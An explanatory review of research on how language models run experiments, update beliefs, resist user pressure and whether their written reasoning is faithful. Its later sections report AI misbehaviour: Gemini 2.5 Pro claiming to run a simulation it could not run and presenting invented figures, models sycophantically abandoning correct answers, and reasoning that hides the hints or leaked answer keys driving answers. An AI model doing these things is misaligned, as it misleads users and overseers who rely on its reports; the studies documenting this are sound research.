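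When the room was described in text, Gemini-3-Flash found all three combinations every time, in 9.1 attempts on average. In a 2018 experiment, people succeeded 65% of the time and averaged 20.7 attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needed fewer attempts than people, about 16 each.

When Xiang and colleagues showed each room only as images, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 39% in rooms with one starting lever and from 67% to 10% in rooms with three. The causal facts were the same, so GPT-5.2 did not meet the second condition for tracking a cause here, though it may have misread the images. Gemini succeeded every time in both formats.

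In the transfer experiment, the models first read the three solutions to another room with the same causal structure but different positions and possibly different colours. People who had already played such a room improved from 20.7 attempts to 13.9. Gemini improved from 9.1 to 7.3, and the other three models showed no reliable gain. People found even the first combination faster, in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. No model found the first combination faster, but Gemini found the second in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3.

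Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply an abstract causal structure straight away, while models first have to connect it to the new room, and they call the gap qualitative. The results don't establish this. Knowing that one lever unlocks three others gives a player little help in finding that lever when everything has moved. The knowledge becomes useful after the first success, when the player can keep the first lever and vary the second, and this is where Gemini improved. People had also practised the game, while the models had only read solutions. Even so, people needed about as many attempts to find the first combination as Gemini had needed without any help (4.8). GPT-5.2's lack of transfer is harder to explain in these ways.

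### Shuffling the results

An agent can choose good experiments without learning anything from their results, because it may already know which ones are likely to work. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave agents false results to test whether the agents were learning from results or relying on what they already knew.

Their agent had to find genes that, when switched off, strongly change some behaviour of human cells, such as the production of an immune signal. In each of five rounds, it chose 128 genes from more than 18,000. After each round, a program looked up the measured effects of those genes in a published dataset and added them to the prompt, noting which genes counted as hits. In the shuffled version, the program randomly reassigned the results among the genes before showing them to the agent.

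These are the average numbers of hits over the five datasets:

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

None of the three agents did worse with shuffled results. Picking genes at random gives about 30 hits, so Claude and Llama did have useful information about genes, but they had it before the first experiment.

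Shuffling is a strong test because it removes only the connection between each gene and its result. The genes, the numbers and the length of the prompt stay the same, and the agent's knowledge of biology is unaffected. An agent that relies on the connection should therefore find fewer hits. Reading the agent's output would be a much weaker test, because the agent has to write a reflection on the results and a research plan in every round, and a model can write both about random noise.

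In at least some of the datasets, the true results contained useful information, without which the test would prove little. In the immune-signal dataset, a standard statistical method that received the true results and Llama's internal representations of the genes found 148 hits, while the Llama agent found 39.

Samiei and colleagues ran an experiment on people that resembles the shuffled one. Some participants proposed tests on a blicket machine that needed all the blickets to activate, but saw the outcomes of another person's tests. Only 12% of them identified the blickets, compared with 69% of participants who saw the outcomes of their own tests. Participants evidently used the outcomes, since seeing the wrong ones made them so much less accurate.

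Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models trained in the usual way do not use feedback when they design experiments. But the shuffled runs covered only three models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model, and used a task in which prior knowledge helps a lot. Another way to test whether newer agents learn from their experiments is to use a task in which prior knowledge does not help.

### Repairing a greenhouse

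*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides such a task. In the repair half of the benchmark, a production system's output has dropped, and an agent must find the cause and recommend a fix. A hidden structural causal model determines the result of every experiment. The systems have realistic names and units, but the benchmark assigns causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses or data centres does not reveal which control matters.

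One of the systems is a greenhouse with a falling yield. The agent receives a report on when the loss began, along with a list of about 25 controls it can set and 26 signals it can measure. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. In each turn it can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, run Python on the data it has collected, or submit an answer.

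The yield is low because irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day instead of the optimal 25.6, which keeps the plants from getting micronutrients and so damages their leaves. The agent cannot see this cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because all three depend on the planting date, which nobody recorded. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls do harm above a certain dose.

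An agent that trusts the correlations may use its experiments to test temperature and moisture. To solve the problem, it has to change only the irrigation frequency, see the yield rise, and then try several frequencies, because one far above 25.6 would lower the yield again. The right setting raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. If correcting the irrigation is the best available fix here, the yield must reach about 1,005. The agent must also explain the problem by naming the misleading correlates, the direction in which each effective control works, and a signal that reveals the hidden cause. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

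One study tested 12 models on 54 systems, six for each of nine causal structures. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

These results are good evidence that the leading agents learn from their experiments. The roles are random, so an agent that ignored its results would have to guess the right control and dose. Even a procedure that tries random settings in each experiment fixed only 8% of the full set of 540 systems, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

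### Where investigations stop

Chen and colleagues could use the hidden model to score every experiment as if it were the final answer, which showed how far each investigation got. The figures below are percentages of the 54 systems in each model's first run, so the last column differs from the averages above.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Also in the right direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Accepted |
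|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but in about half of the systems they never reached the right dose or added the necessary second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to find a control that mattered. In some systems, as in the first hospital, the correlation in the records has the opposite sign to the causal effect, so an agent that follows it turns the control in the harmful direction.

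Agents that ran a working fix later recommended it 95% of the time, so they seldom failed to recognise success. However, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause. The fix alone might be enough for an engineer, but someone who wants to predict what will happen when conditions change also needs the explanation.

Agents did worst on systems where two independent causes each produced part of the loss. GPT-6 Astra fixed the system in 1 of 18 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 0 of 18, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 1 of 60. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, fully repairing one recovers 50% of the possible improvement, short of the required 90%.

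The GPT-6 models fixed half or more of the systems in which two controls work mainly together, so they can combine controls when they have to. One possible reason they did better on these systems than on those with two independent causes is that neither control does much alone, so the agent has to keep looking. With two independent causes, repairing one produces a clear improvement that seems to confirm the diagnosis, much as hearing yes to 8-10-12 seems to confirm the participant's guess. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and running too few experiments might also account for the difference.

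Systems with a hidden subgroup, where a treatment helps some units and harms others, were about as hard. They also contain a second cause. In three of its 60 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which units to treat, but each time it left out the fix for the second cause.

### When the question is already given

In the benchmark's other half, the agent receives a question, such as whether changing one variable affects another, instead of having to work out what to ask. It has up to four turns to request data or experiments and answer. On the simplest yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one scaffold. Without any data, they got about half right, so their high scores did not come from guessing from the story. Gemini 3.1 Pro got between 96% and 100% of these questions right, but only 2% of its repairs were accepted.

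Working out what to test probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Effects are also easier to find in the question worlds because these have no hidden variables and use categories instead of continuous doses.

Scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra, the best repairer, answered 94% of the simple questions correctly when it could write code in a single loop, 76% when it could not run code, and 62% in a scaffold that divided the work into planning, analysis and interpretation. That last scaffold was the best one for Claude Opus 5.5 on the harder questions, 94% of which Claude answered correctly. Testing both models with only that scaffold would have made Astra look poor at causal questions.

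Chen and colleagues also kept an evidence ledger for the question half. A language model read each turn and marked whether the agent had computed the right quantity from enough data and obtained a result that supported the correct answer. In runs without a turn limit, agents that had found such evidence answered correctly 91% of the time. But 35% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer had also found it. Both figures can hold if most runs find good evidence, because the few that still answer wrongly can make up a large share of the failures. The ledger is fairly reliable, since its marks matched a human annotator's on 85% of 48 sampled turns.

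### A script that does nearly as well

A simple program repaired nearly as many systems as the best agent, which makes the agents' repair scores look less impressive. The program takes one batch of measurements, ranks every control by its correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the one or two that helped most. With the same 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the 54 systems, while GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, fixed 53%. On the full set of 540, the program fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

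The program starts from correlations but bases every recommendation on an experiment. Its success suggests that correlations are a good guide to which experiments to run, even where they are a poor basis for action. It also means that an agent could reach a fix rate of about 50% by following the same routine, without anything like a scientist's reasoning.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. The program was written with knowledge of the kind of problem it would be given, and it keeps all its data in memory, while the agents had to work out a strategy from a written description. But the program explains the causes poorly, and it fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or a hidden subgroup. GPT-6 Astra's correct explanations are therefore better evidence of causal understanding than its fix rate.

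### Memory, chance and prior knowledge

In the standard set-up, an agent sees only its last result and its own notes from the previous turn, and must use code to retrieve anything else. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full conversation instead, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, from 4% to 19%. The share of systems that Claude Opus 5.5 fixed rose by 13 points, but the share it also explained correctly hardly rose. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Some of the failures in the main results were therefore due to poor note-taking, and giving an agent its whole history may improve its work.

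Chance variation between runs makes these comparisons less certain. GPT-6.1 Sol was accepted in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three identical runs, yet the usual significance test gives p = 0.003 for the difference between the first two. GPT-6 Astra's gain from full history has p = 0.02 and comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because the 56% reached with full history is also higher than the 48% and 39% in the model's other two standard runs. Repeating the runs would reduce this uncertainty more than testing more models.

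A more basic objection is that the benchmark deliberately makes prior knowledge useless. A real grower knows that irrigation affects yield and would check it early. A model that starts with the most plausible control is behaving sensibly, but it gains no advantage in these systems. The scores therefore probably understate how useful the agents would be in a real greenhouse. However, the random roles help test whether a model tracks causes, because it can't find the right answer by telling a plausible story about plants. Chen and colleagues suggest adding systems in which prior knowledge narrows the search without settling it, which would be closer to ordinary science.

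OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also all released newer models since these tests. Higher fix rates alone would be weak evidence of how the newer models work, since the script already repairs half of the systems. Repairing systems with two independent causes would be better evidence of progress, because ranking the controls and testing the top few has repaired none of them.

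## Revising beliefs when evidence arrives

After an experiment, Bayes' rule determines how far the experimenter's beliefs should move. It starts with the prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the result, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posteriors:

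P(hypothesis | result) = P(result | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(result)

Suppose doctors are considering three hypotheses about a treatment when a small trial gives a clearly favourable result.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Small benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Large benefit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

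The products add up to 0.33, so the posterior for a large benefit is 0.16 / 0.33, or about 0.48. A large benefit was the least likely hypothesis and is now the most likely, though its probability is still slightly below one half. If a second, independent trial gives the same result, these posteriors become the new priors, and the updated probabilities are about 0.03, 0.27 and 0.71.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far someone's stated probabilities are from the correct posterior. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the correct probability by the natural logarithm of the correct probability divided by the stated one, and then adds up the results. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. For a doctor who ignores the first trial and keeps the prior, it is

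0.152 ln(0.152/0.5) + 0.364 ln(0.364/0.3) + 0.485 ln(0.485/0.2) ≈ 0.32

The divergence is measured in nats. It would be infinite for a doctor who became certain of a large benefit, because that doctor would assign zero probability to the other two hypotheses, which have a combined probability of 52% in the correct posterior. No later evidence could raise either probability above zero.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

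Probabilities can also contradict each other, whatever the evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about the 2028 US presidential election in two separate conversations. It gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would win. Suppose a bettor uses these probabilities to set prices, and pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a Democrat wins and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if anyone else does. The bettor spends $1.05 and collects $1 whoever wins, for a certain loss of 5 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Someone can construct one whenever a person's probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

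The researchers tested three such rules, with ten scenarios for each. An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1, two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, and a stricter condition should never be more likely than a looser one. Gemini broke the last rule when it gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

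When each question had its own conversation, the three models tested broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions were asked in sequence in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, in one of 30.

The high violation rate across conversations is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because their answers contain some randomness and the researchers counted any deviation, however small, as a violation. But the low rate within a conversation is easy to achieve, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100%. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass all three tests.

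*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead measured the size of the inconsistency as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts about stock returns. The inconsistency was substantial, and adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it tenfold. These forecasts fail the second condition for tracking a cause, because such details don't change the facts of the problem.

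### Animals and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested whether models update correctly, using two games. In 20 Questions, the model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rates how well each candidate animal fits the answers so far. The exact probabilities, such as the chance that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for an otter, are unknown, so the researchers also asked the model for them one at a time and combined them with Bayes' rule. This tests only whether the model's ratings are consistent with its own probabilities, so a model that wrongly gave ostriches a high probability of being able to fly could still get a perfect score.

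ProteinWorld judges a model's updated beliefs against an outside standard. For each world, the researchers generate eight classes of protein with invented names, assign each class a random distribution of hidden attributes, and define six experiments that give information about those attributes. The prompt contains all of these distributions, the prior and the results so far, and the model has to return the posterior. Since the names and numbers are new, the model can't recall the answer.

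Without written reasoning, five open-weight models finished both games with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than a program that used Bayes' rule. The program also chose its own experiments, so the gap reflects the models' poor choices of experiment as well as poor updating.

An example with four proteins shows the typical error of the better models. A measurement came out at −1.47. The average is −0.78 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.94 for one called Nebulase, and the result was practically impossible for the other two. The priors were equal and the likelihoods were about 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase, so the posterior for Xylocorein was 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the two correctly, but its KL divergence was about 0.32 nats, the same as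 for the doctor who ignored the trial.

When it reasoned in writing, Gemma stated the formula, calculated each likelihood and got 0.967. The three models tested with reasoning came close to the exact posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the Bayesian program did. Their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut off by the length limit. The models often kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

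These results are stronger evidence of calculation than a high score on yes-or-no questions. A model is very unlikely to guess several probabilities to three decimal places, and the new numbers in each world make shortcuts less useful. In 20 Questions, reasoning also helped all three models, and the best one stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that scaffolds that do the updating for the model may no longer be necessary. In one such scaffold, BED-LLM, the model only estimates how likely the answer to a given question is to be yes for a given animal, and a program does the rest. When the researchers gave reasoning models a plain prompt instead, the models identified the animals about as often as with the scaffold. However, the prompt included instructions to list candidates and calculate how much each question would reveal, so the models didn't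 have to work out the method themselves.

### A simulation that never ran

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways, and no formula gives the likelihoods exactly. A common solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random examples of each protein and averages how well they fit the results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one. According to Google's summary of its reasoning, the model nevertheless described drawing the samples, called the result a "reliable estimate", and reported probabilities. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it approximated the answer by hand and ruled out two proteins completely. When they gave it a Python environment, it wrote and ran a correct program with a million samples per protein.

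| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The answer from the imaginary simulation has a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. Leaving all four proteins at the prior of 0.25 would have given 0.04, so the model would have done much better by ignoring the evidence. This is a clear case of plausible text in place of a calculation. The model described the method accurately and its numbers looked like simulation output, so a reader could have found the error only by noticing that the model had no tool to run the simulation.

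Gemini 2.5 Pro is a model from 2025, and not every model in this study has the problem. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. Over all 40 games in the hard world, using code brought Gemini's divergence close to zero and made it as successful as the Bayesian program.

### When the likelihoods are wrong

ProteinWorld supplies the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods, and the true protein is always on the list. Real inquiry provides none of this. A doctor, for example, has to judge how probable the trial result would be if the treatment did nothing, which depends on how the hospital chose its patients and what else affects recovery. The true explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of. Success in ProteinWorld therefore shows that a model can do the calculation, but not that it can come up with sensible numbers for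 it.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' updated beliefs with what Bayes' rule gives for the priors and likelihoods that the models themselves supplied. Some ways of presenting the evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to make the models use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did, and the researchers infer that the probabilities the models assumed were wrong.

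Suppose two newspapers report the same favourable trial, and a reader mistakes the reports for two independent trials. Applying Bayes' rule to each report raises the reader's probability of a large benefit to 0.71, when it should have stayed at 0.48 after the first. Someone who habitually gives less weight to a second report would end up closer to 0.48, even though they would be breaking Bayes' rule given their assumption that the trials were independent. A departure from the rule is therefore not always a failure to follow the facts, because an update that follows it can still be badly wrong when its assumptions are false.

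### Updating without being asked

In Filbry's games, someone asks the model for its probabilities after every result and shows it the whole history. An agent repairing a greenhouse isn't asked, so it has to notice for itself that a result matters and use it to decide what to do next.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of updating with a simulated traveller who has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The model must estimate the preferences to recommend well, although nobody asks it to. After each round, the researchers measure its accuracy on 100 new sets of flights.

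A program that used Bayes' rule improved from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. Most of the eight language models hardly improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Llama 3 70B improved more, from 45% to 58%. People improved from 39% to 47%. Random choice would give 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did extending the game to 30 rounds.

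Part of the models' failure was that they didn't make good use of beliefs about the traveller that they could state when asked. When the researchers asked them directly about the traveller's preferences, such as how much price mattered, and had a program choose flights based on the answers, the program's choices were generally better than the models' own.

Prior knowledge can hide a model's failure to revise its beliefs. When real people took the traveller's place, the untrained models did well from the start but still did not improve with feedback. Qiu and colleagues say the models started well because people's preferences are fairly predictable (most like cheap flights, for instance). A user given sensible recommendations might easily assume that the model was learning about them.

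The researchers also trained three small models to imitate either the Bayesian program or an "oracle" that always knew the right flight. The table shows accuracy after the last round.

| Model and task | Untrained | Imitating the oracle | Imitating the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
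| Gemma 2 9B, web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, web shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The Bayesian program is often wrong in the first rounds, yet the models learned more from it than from the oracle's perfect answers. The program's guesses show how to learn from feedback because they change as the evidence comes in, whereas the oracle picks the right flight before anyone could know the user's preferences. The shopping results suggest that the models learned something general about adjusting to a user, since they had trained only on flights and the shopping task uses real products with long descriptions. The results also mean that next-word prediction can teach models to update their beliefs if the text demonstrates updating, much as Lampinen and colleagues found for experimenting.

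Qiu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their results don't show whether the models that did well in ProteinWorld would update their beliefs without being asked. Other evidence is mixed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing games with hidden information updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first but got worse over long interactions. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated ones.

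*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to new data, and their first update seems to have overwritten most of their prior beliefs. The test relies on the fact that a rational person can't predict the direction of their own next update, because anyone who expects tomorrow's result to raise their confidence should raise it today. The gene-hunting agents that did no worse with shuffled results underreacted instead. Those were older models without written reasoning, working on another task, so the two findings can both be right.

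### Giving way to a user

Language models often change their answers when a user repeats "I'm pretty sure the answer is X", even though the repetition doesn't change the facts of the problem. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the question "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of previously correct judgments.

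A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. After an objection, Bayes' rule gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.06), so the model should be 60% sure. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, it should remain 90% sure. In either case, repeating the objection should barely change the model's confidence, because a user who has objected once will probably object again whether the answer is right or wrong. When a model yields to a user, any loss of confidence beyond what the objection justifies is revision without evidence.

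In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from justified updating by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party. An unknown user's opinion is no stronger evidence than a stranger's, so any additional shift toward the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy. They found such shifts in several models, on questions such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. In their illustration, a model's confidence in a view rises from 70% to 95% after it learns that the user holds that view. That would be justified only if the user were about eight times as likely to hold the view when it is true as when it is false.

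Whether a model gives in to a user depends heavily on whether it can check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), scripted users pushed an answer three times in conversations with eight recent models, which ran without written reasoning. The models adopted wrong answers to simple factual questions 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and in 48% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

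Models made most of these concessions on puzzles they could not reliably solve, where they usually had no correct belief to abandon. Among the harder puzzles, they gave way in 35.5% of conversations about those they could not reliably solve and 3.5% of conversations about those they could. When a model lacks a correct belief, it is reasonable for it to move somewhat towards a confident user's answer, but not to present that answer as correct.

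With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted a wrong answer to a reasoning problem. They also solved nearly all of the harder puzzles before the user objected, so this result doesn't show how they would respond on problems they can't solve. How the user argued made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15% of all conversations, slightly more often than fallacious arguments or emotional appeals. In 84% of the conversations that ended in a concession, the model first conceded after the user's first objection.

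A model that never gave way would score perfectly on such tests, but nobody could correct it. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore put the same pressure on a model after both correct and incorrect answers. They used d′ to measure how well the model distinguished users who were right from users who were wrong. A d′ of zero means that the model concedes equally often to both groups. Conceding to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones gives a d′ of about 1.7.

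Two GPT-6 models had d′ scores between 1.5 and 1.8 and conceded to wrong users at most 25% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, so the objections did not help it choose which answers to change. When asked to double-check, it changed only 4% of its correct answers, so uncertainty alone does not explain its concessions. However, a model's wrong answers may come from harder questions, so a high d′ could partly reflect lower confidence on those questions rather than an assessment of what the user said.

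Five of the seven models became more likely to concede when the user named a textbook, even though the user never described what the book said and the models couldn't look it up. When the user was wrong, the book didn't exist. Citations also made four models worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong.

Telling models to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made them concede less often, whether the user was right or wrong. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama conceded to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for right users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less often to both groups, and it got no better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones.

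Models resisted pressure from users much better when the prompt contained a fact that settled whether to grant the request. In a customer-service test, the prompt included the result of the user's identity check. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never changed an account without a valid check, however hard the user pushed.

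## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Gemini 2.5 Pro's description of running a simulation in ProteinWorld had to be false, because the model had no tool that could run one. Most written reasoning is harder to check. A model may write that it adjusted the first hospital's figures for severity, but have reached its answer of 70% in some other way.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what determined the answer, whether or not the model needed the text to reach that answer. A person can add two numbers mentally and afterwards write an accurate account that played no part in the sum. Text can also be necessary without being faithful. A person who keeps count with pencil strokes needs them, but a stranger can't tell from the strokes what the person was counting or how.

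Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or compare the reasoning with the computation inside the network.

### Planting a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the first method to Miles Turpin and colleagues. In 2023 they put misleading cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a remark that an expert favoured one option. The models' answers shifted towards the option the cue suggested, but their written reasoning never mentioned the cue.

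*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The rate was below 2% when reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit the hints for reward.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model answered B the first time and D the second, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the written reasoning and judged whether it relied on the hint. An alternative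 procedure first searched for telltale phrases and, if it found none, used a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosed, judged by Claude | Disclosed, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this option | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
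| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

By Claude's judgment, the overall disclosure rate was 70%. It ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate.

The two figures for the professor are so far apart because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Many models apparently mentioned the opinion and then presented the conclusion as their own. Whether that counts as disclosure depends partly on the definition. A model's disclosure rate also depends on the particular test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 75% of hints in this experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a less strict judge and possible updates to the model.

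Some of the answers may also have changed by chance, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. When Young merely moved the target option to the top of the list, models switched to it 186 times in 5,976 attempts, or about 3%. If about that many switches would have happened anyway, the models may have had no influence to disclose in more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row.

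*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option D more closely, and the bad argument it then writes might determine the answer. The text would leave out part of the cause but report the rest correctly.

The models mentioned the hint far less often in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. A rough keyword count found mentions in 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models suppress the information, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many may have just given a short reply. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

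### Predicting the next answer from the explanation

If an explanation reports what determined a model's answer, it should help a reader predict what the model will do when the facts change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

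Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them. If they were only plausible arguments for the answer, a stronger model should have written equally useful ones.

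Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, a car had to kill either four men by continuing straight or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle can't have determined both answers, since only the sex of the pedestrians had changed.

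The test measures whether an explanation is informative, not whether the model used it to reach its answer. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations given before and after the answer, and one given afterwards can't have produced it. They reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions in which a model makes a plainly illogical step and presents it as sound. To test whether the models could recognise these steps, the researchers showed them their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. The researchers take the first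 result as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but the second makes it much weaker evidence.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

A model's answer might be effectively fixed before it writes its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing the written reasoning, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. If the answer depends on the reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer.

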